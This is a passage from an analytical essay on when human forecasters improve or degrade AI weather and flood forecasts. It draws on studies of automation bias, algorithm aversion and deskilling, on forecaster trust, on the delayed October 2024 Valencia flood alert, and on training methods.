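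At danger level 4, the second highest, the ratio for avalanches triggered by people fell instead of rising. Techel and colleagues think skiers probably stayed off the slopes because of the forecast, so here too a warning may have changed the result.

### River forecasts

The strongest result in favour of human forecasters comes from rivers in the western United States. *The value of forecasters in the loop in real time flood forecasting* compares AI river models with the forecasts issued by the California Nevada River Forecast Center (CNRFC), whereas many earlier studies had tested AI on reconstructed past conditions against simple baselines. The centre divides its region into 11 areas so that several forecasters can work on different problems at once, according to CNRFC's *Flood forecasting*.

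The centre's forecasts were better than the AI models' at lead times up to 96 hours, both in general and for flood alerts. This was true even when the AI models were given the weather that was later observed, while the centre worked from biased forecasts. PreventionWeb's *The value of forecasters-in-the-loop in real-time flood forecasting* attributes this to forecasters who compensated for poor rain forecasts, and adds that the AI models lost accuracy faster as lead time grew. Eos' *Keeping humans in the loop improves flood forecasting* reports that the advantage is greatest for extreme events at long lead times.

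This is good evidence for keeping the centre's whole system, but weaker evidence about the forecasters' own changes. The official forecast combines a physics-based river model, a forecaster's judgement and the centre's knowledge of local conditions, while the AI model worked alone. Measuring the effect of the forecasters' changes would require rerunning the centre's river model on the same floods without those changes.

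Another comparison favors the AI model. *Knowledge‐Guided Machine Learning for Operational Flood Forecasting* tests an AI river model called FHNN against official National Weather Service forecasts, which experts also prepare with a physics-based model. FHNN infers the current state of a river basin from recent data, predicts the flow from it, and revises that state as new measurements arrive. River forecasters do much of that revision by hand. *Physics meets machine learning in a flood model that outperforms both alone* (2026), a press account, reports that FHNN predicted river flow more accurately than the agency's current tools and without manual recalibration. The two comparisons used different rivers and AI models, so both results may be right. An AI model that updates itself well may be harder to beat than the ones in the California test.

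American river forecasters call their manual changes "modifiers". These can alter the rain that goes into the river model, the assumed soil moisture, or the unit hydrograph, a curve that describes how quickly rain on a basin reaches the river. Evidence from floods between 1990 and 2018 in four watersheds of the Ohio River basin suggests that forecasters would do better to make none of these changes in winter, though adjusting the unit hydrograph might help in summer.

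### Whether large changes help more than small ones

These results suggest that forecasters should leave routine forecasts alone and save their changes for unusual situations. The temperature record supports this directly. The hurricane forecasters' good results for rapid intensification are consistent with it, as is the report that California's forecasters did best on extreme events. The Weather Prediction Center's advantage over ECMWF's rain forecasts nearly doubled in five years. Drawing on their own experience, Novak and colleagues believe a key reason was that forecasters started from the best guidance and changed it only when they were confident.

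But the other records are inconclusive. The forecasters' advantage for extreme rain had mostly disappeared by the third day, and a good automatic blend matched them even on the first. The Swiss comparison doesn't record how far the forecasters moved from the models, so it can't distinguish large changes from small ones. Even in the Ohio floods, which were not routine situations, the results depended on the season and the kind of change.

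Large changes may also reduce error more per change but less in total, because there are fewer of them. Suppose forecasters make 100 small changes where MOS is wrong by 4°F on average, and three large ones where it is wrong by 12°F (all four figures are invented). A 5 percent reduction cuts the error by 0.2°F per small change, or 20°F in total. A 15 percent reduction cuts it by 1.8°F per large change, but only 5.4°F in total. An agency that banned small changes would lose most of the improvement in its average score. It might still ban them if they took up hours that forecasters needed for the dangerous cases.

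The size of a change is also a crude indicator of whether the forecaster had a good reason for it. One forecaster might add a metre to a flood peak because two hill gauges have measured twice the predicted rain, and another because last year's flood frightened her. Both changes are large, and a reviewer couldn't distinguish them using any of these records, but could with an override log that includes reasons.

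### Accepting wrong output and rejecting good output

People can trust an automatic forecast too much or too little. Automation bias is the tendency to accept its output even when other evidence shows it is wrong, or to overlook a danger because the software did not flag it. Algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject a good model, especially after seeing it make a mistake.

In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick had volunteers watch instruments and respond to events in a simulated flight task. Some had a computer aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to announce an event, volunteers with the aid responded about 59 percent of the time, compared with 97 percent for those without it. Some also followed the aid's wrong advice even though instruments they knew to be reliable contradicted it.

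A flood forecaster could fail in two ways. She might approve a low AI forecast while the gauge is a metre above it, or never look at a small river because the software lists only the large ones. Tools that direct attention make the second mistake more likely. In *Towards a Future Forecast Process*, Ramsdale (2024) of the UK Met Office describes research on using past severe weather warnings to train software that would recommend which times and places a forecaster should examine. He says forecasters have too much data and, under pressure, turn to familiar sources that are not necessarily the best. The software could relieve that pressure, but someone would still have to check some of the places it leaves out.

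*Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reports the best-known experiments on the opposite mistake. Participants had to predict outcomes such as how well business students would do. Some first saw a statistical model's predictions and how accurate they were. All then chose whether to be paid according to the model's predictions or a person's. Those who had seen the model's predictions were less likely to choose it, even if they had seen it do better than the person. They had learned that the model made mistakes and judged these more harshly than the person's.

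In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018), the same researchers found that people were more likely to choose an imperfect model if they could adjust its predictions, even slightly. An agency could win forecasters over to a new AI model by letting them adjust its forecasts, but some of the small edits in its records may then be there mainly because people like having some control over the forecast.

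Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm Appreciation*, found that ordinary people often followed advice more closely when they thought it came from an algorithm rather than a person, so aversion isn't universal. The participants usually hadn't recently seen the algorithm fail.

### How good judgement can make a good model worse

The effect of both mistakes depends on how often the model is wrong. Let w be the share of AI forecasts that are wrong, h the share of wrong forecasts that a forecaster puts right, and f the share of correct forecasts that she spoils. Her changes reduce the number of wrong forecasts when

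w × h > (1 − w) × f

Automation bias lowers h, the share of wrong forecasts that a forecaster corrects, and algorithm aversion raises f, the share of correct forecasts that she spoils. Suppose h is 60 percent and f is 10 percent. If 30 forecasts out of 100 are wrong, she corrects 18 and spoils 7, which leaves 19 wrong. If the agency then installs a better model that is wrong only 10 times in 100, she corrects 6 and spoils 9, which leaves 13 wrong. Her overrides now add three errors, although h and f have not changed. At these rates, she helps only if the model is wrong more than one time in seven.

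Telling her to trust the new model more would lower f, but it would probably lower h too. Showing her which kinds of forecast the new model still gets wrong would be more useful, because she could then concentrate her changes on those.

Experiments in other fields also show that the benefit of combining people with AI depends on which does better alone. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments. On average, people with AI did better than people alone, but worse than the better of the two working alone, by 0.23 standard deviations. If errors in a flood forecast had a standard deviation of 20 cm, that would be about 5 cm. Combinations outperformed the better of the two on average when people alone had been better than the AI, but fell short of it when the AI alone had been better. The losses were concentrated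 in tasks that required a decision, while tasks such as writing text showed more promise.

### Trained forecasters

Most volunteers in such experiments have used the model for only minutes and are not responsible for the result. DWD's forecasters spent six months with AICON before it became fully operational, and any forecaster can check a model against radar, gauges and other models. Forecasters also find out the next day whether they were right, which few other decision-makers do. These are good reasons to expect forecasters to correct more errors and spoil fewer correct forecasts than volunteers would.

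Expertise doesn't remove the problem, though. Logg and colleagues also tested national security professionals who made forecasts regularly. They gave less weight to the algorithm's advice than ordinary people did, and this reduced their accuracy. In the storm testbed described earlier, trained forecasters sometimes made the automated guidance worse.

The average from Vaccaro and colleagues is also hard to apply to a weather office because their comparison requires three scores for the same task: people alone, the AI alone, and both together. Forecast agencies usually have only the last two. The Weather Prediction Center's forecasters did no better than the best automatic guidance, and the hurricane centre's Atlantic track forecasts in 2025 were mostly a little worse than DeepMind's up to three days ahead. Both results look like the laboratory average, but without a score for unaided forecasters,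 nobody can say whether those offices lost accuracy by accepting bad guidance or by changing good guidance.

### What American forecasters think of AI guidance

Forecasters seem less hostile to AI than the term "algorithm aversion" suggests. For *National Weather Service (NWS) Forecasters' Perceptions of AI/ML*, Wirz, Demuth and colleagues (2024) interviewed 29 forecasters about either severe storms or coastal fog between October 2021 and July 2023. Seventeen knew from the start that the new guidance they were reviewing used AI. The other 12 read the same technical description without the AI label and learned only at the end that the guidance used AI.

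None of the 12 said the label made them think less of the product, and several said they cared only about how well it performed. Some became more enthusiastic. One admitted to associating machine learning with "newer, better, shinier" science, but added that this probably wasn't the right way to think about it. An agency should worry about such enthusiasm too, because it could lead a forecaster to accept a poor product.

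None of the 29 opposed the use of AI, but Wirz and colleagues caution that opponents may have declined to take part or kept quiet in front of researchers developing such tools. Participants did worry that AI would struggle with rare extremes, that colleagues would rely on a model outside the conditions it had learned from, and that AI might replace them. Some also held beliefs that could make them too trusting, such as that AI guidance has no human bias or that it improves by itself after every forecast, though most models don't change until developers retrain them.

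People may rate forecasts on a screen differently from how they talk about them in an interview. McGovern's *Understanding and Evaluating Trust in AI Forecasts* describes a trial at the Hazardous Weather Testbed in spring 2024, in which forecasters and researchers rated seven-day forecasts from three AI models and the GFS. They put the GFS first on 11 of 20 days and GraphCast, the highest-rated AI model, first on four, but their average ratings of the two over the trial were statistically similar. Forecasters and other participants agreed on both the best model overall and the best AI model.

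The participants preferred the GFS more often than it scored best on objective measures. McGovern suggests that they liked its realistic detail. A sharp rain band can look more convincing than an AI model's smoother one even if it is 200 km from where the rain falls. Unlike people in the experiments, who reacted to a mistake, these participants may have reacted to how the maps looked. The conditions also favoured the GFS. All the AI models started from its analysis, although their developers had trained them on ECMWF data. Participants judged every forecast against that same GFS analysis.

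McGovern says forecasters come to trust a product in overlapping phases. They first encounter it, then look into how it works and how it has performed, and finally watch it in live operations. Forecasters in the interviews also wanted hands-on experience before judging a product. A training course can cover the first two phases, but the third requires time on shift, and dangerous weather may not occur while the forecaster is watching.

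### Valencia, October 2024

Better forecasts and better-judged overrides can't prevent a disaster if the authority responsible for alerting people waits too long. On 29 October 2024, extreme rain fell on the hills inland of Valencia, Spain. The state weather agency, AEMET, raised its rain warning for part of the province to red, its highest level, soon after 07:30. The regional government, which was in charge of the emergency response, sent its alert to mobile phones at 20:11, more than 12 hours later. By then, water was running through towns south of the city, and many people were trapped in cars, garages and ground-floor homes. More than 200 people died in the province.

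No forecaster had overruled an AI model, and the weather agency had not held back its warning. The University of Valencia had cancelled the day's classes the evening before because of the forecast, so an institution could act on the information available. Regional leaders later blamed the river basin authority, a national body, for failing to pass on river readings promptly during the afternoon. The basin authority disputed this. Late readings could help explain why officials did not know which towns would flood first, but not why people had no phone alert about rain for which the weather agency had issued its highest-level warning that morning.

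The delay also shows why defaults matter outside the forecast office. When an alert goes out only if officials approve it, they can delay it for hours without ever deciding against it. If the rule had been that a red warning leads to a phone alert within an hour unless a named official stops it, anyone who wanted to wait would have had to override the rule and record a reason.

Such a rule would cause some false alarms. A red warning can cover a large area where only a few valleys flood, and people who receive several frightening alerts on dry afternoons may ignore the next one. The first message could therefore tell people to stay away from riverbeds and underground garages, and authorities could order evacuations only where gauges or witnesses confirm the danger. This proposal is based on the timeline and does not describe Spanish procedure.

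### Skills that forecasters rarely use

Forecasters may get worse at overriding a model if it is nearly always right. Novak and colleagues cite the meteorologist Lance Bosart, who feared in 2003 that with more automation forecasters would lose the ability to recognise when to depart from the guidance. Stuart, Hartfield and colleagues (2022), in *The Evolving Role of Humans in Weather Prediction and Communication*, ask whether editing an automated forecast is really forecasting. They expect that American forecasters may in future edit the guidance only for high-impact events. Forecasters would then have little recent practice when they face the hardest cases.

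No weather record here measures such a loss of skill, so the evidence comes from other professions. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) covers four Polish centres where doctors had begun to use AI to spot growths in the bowel. In examinations without AI, doctors found at least one such growth in 28.4 percent of patients before AI was introduced and in 22.4 percent afterwards. Patients and workloads may also have changed, so AI may not account for the whole drop.

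In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Casner, Geven and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a simulator. The pilots could still fly by hand reasonably well, but they had more trouble with the thinking that automation usually did for them, such as keeping track of their position and recognising a failed instrument. If forecasters are similar, they will still know how to draw a rain map long after they have become slow to notice a storm missing from the analysis.

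The monthly shift without AI proposed earlier for the river town would therefore preserve only part of the skill. If floods threaten on one day in 50 and a forecaster works 12 unaided shifts a year, she would face a threatening flood without AI about once in four years. The shifts would keep her familiar with the fallback model and provide the missing score for people working alone, but most of her practice would be with quiet rivers. On a day when a flood did threaten, the service would also have to let someone else use the AI forecast, because withholding it from the public for training would be hard to defend.

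Replays of past floods can supply the difficult cases. The trainer shows only what was available at each hour to the forecaster, who issues a forecast before seeing more. In some replays the AI forecast should be seriously wrong, and in others it should be right but surprising. If every exercise contained a fault, she would learn to reject the model (algorithm aversion). A mixture also lets the service estimate h, the share of wrong AI forecasts she corrects, and f, the share of correct ones she spoils. Twenty replays would give only a rough estimate for one person, but a team's results over several years could show whether either rate was changing.

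A service can also write down what its experienced forecasters know. *Community HydroAgent* (2026) proposes CHA-Flood, a system that uses language models within fixed hydrological rules to imitate part of these forecasters' reasoning. The system compares current rain, soil wetness and river levels with those in similar past floods to estimate a plausible range for the flood's peak and total volume, then uses that range to choose settings for a physics-based river model. People review the forecast before any warning goes out. In tests on the South Yamhill River basin, the observed peaks and volumes fell within the estimated ranges, and the simulations improved for several floods.

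Such a system could help a new forecaster see why a veteran would have doubted the river model. But if she reads its explanation before forming her own view, she gets little practice at questioning the model herself. At least during training, the service could hide the explanation until she has written down her forecast and her reason for it.
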